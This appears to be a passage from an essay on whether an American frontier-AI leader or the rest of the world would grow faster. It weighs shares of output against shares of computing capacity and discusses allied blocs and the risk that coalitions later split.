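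Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* goes further and argues that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose their economic and political leverage. It assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers collect most of the gains. Even on those assumptions, the Netherlands would keep some leverage as long as the leader needed ASML's machines. Countries that export only goods with many other suppliers would have much less.

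### Output or computing power

The two sides disagree most about what determines the pace of growth. If it depends on total output, an American leader has about a quarter of what matters. If it depends on AI computing capacity, the United States has about 74 percent, on the incomplete data available. With the same k as before, the two shares give nearly opposite results:

| What determines growth | American share | United States alone | Rest of the world, pooled |
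|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 25% | 120 years | 40 years |
| AI computing capacity | 74% | 41 years | 115 years |

In reality, output and computing capacity would both matter. Suppose that each side's effective size is its share of output to the power w, multiplied by its share of computing capacity to the power 1 − w. The two sides are equally large when w is about 0.49. The rest of the world grows faster if w is higher than that, and the United States grows faster if it is lower.

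Nobody knows how much weight to give computing capacity relative to existing factories, and the right weight would probably change over time. Computing capacity would matter more while most progress came from AI software, and factories would matter more once the leader wanted to build robots, mines and power stations. Chips also wear out, and the leader would need foreign machines to make new ones. Its 74 percent share of computing capacity is therefore a better guide to how much research it could do at first than to how long it could keep expanding.

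The other main disagreement is about timing. Kokotajlo's view holds only if AI cuts the time needed to build chip factories and other industry to months. Davidson's requires only that some important parts of that industry take longer to build than the AI lead lasts. The history of chipmaking favours Davidson, but human engineers did all of that work, so it is weak evidence about how long the same work would take with millions of capable AI researchers.

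### A leader with allies

An American leader could avoid much of the problem by staying in the same bloc as its suppliers. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's output. The bloc could include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, which make many of the chips and machines that the United States would otherwise have to replace.

In the earlier example, the bloc, with 55 percent of world output, would reach runaway growth in 55 years, compared with 67 for everyone else. After 50 years, it would produce 79 percent of world output. But a united world would reach runaway growth 25 years sooner than the bloc, so the bloc's members would have to value their lead over outsiders very highly to prefer this to a united world.

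The bloc would need the scale of many countries, though not of the whole world. It would also find it harder than a single country would to keep its technology from outsiders. If technology spreads freely through trade, the leader gains less by getting ahead, but the others are also less likely to leave it behind.

Members might also fear that the bloc would later split. Forethought illustrates this with 100 people who each control 1 percent of world output. If 51 of them can unite and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.
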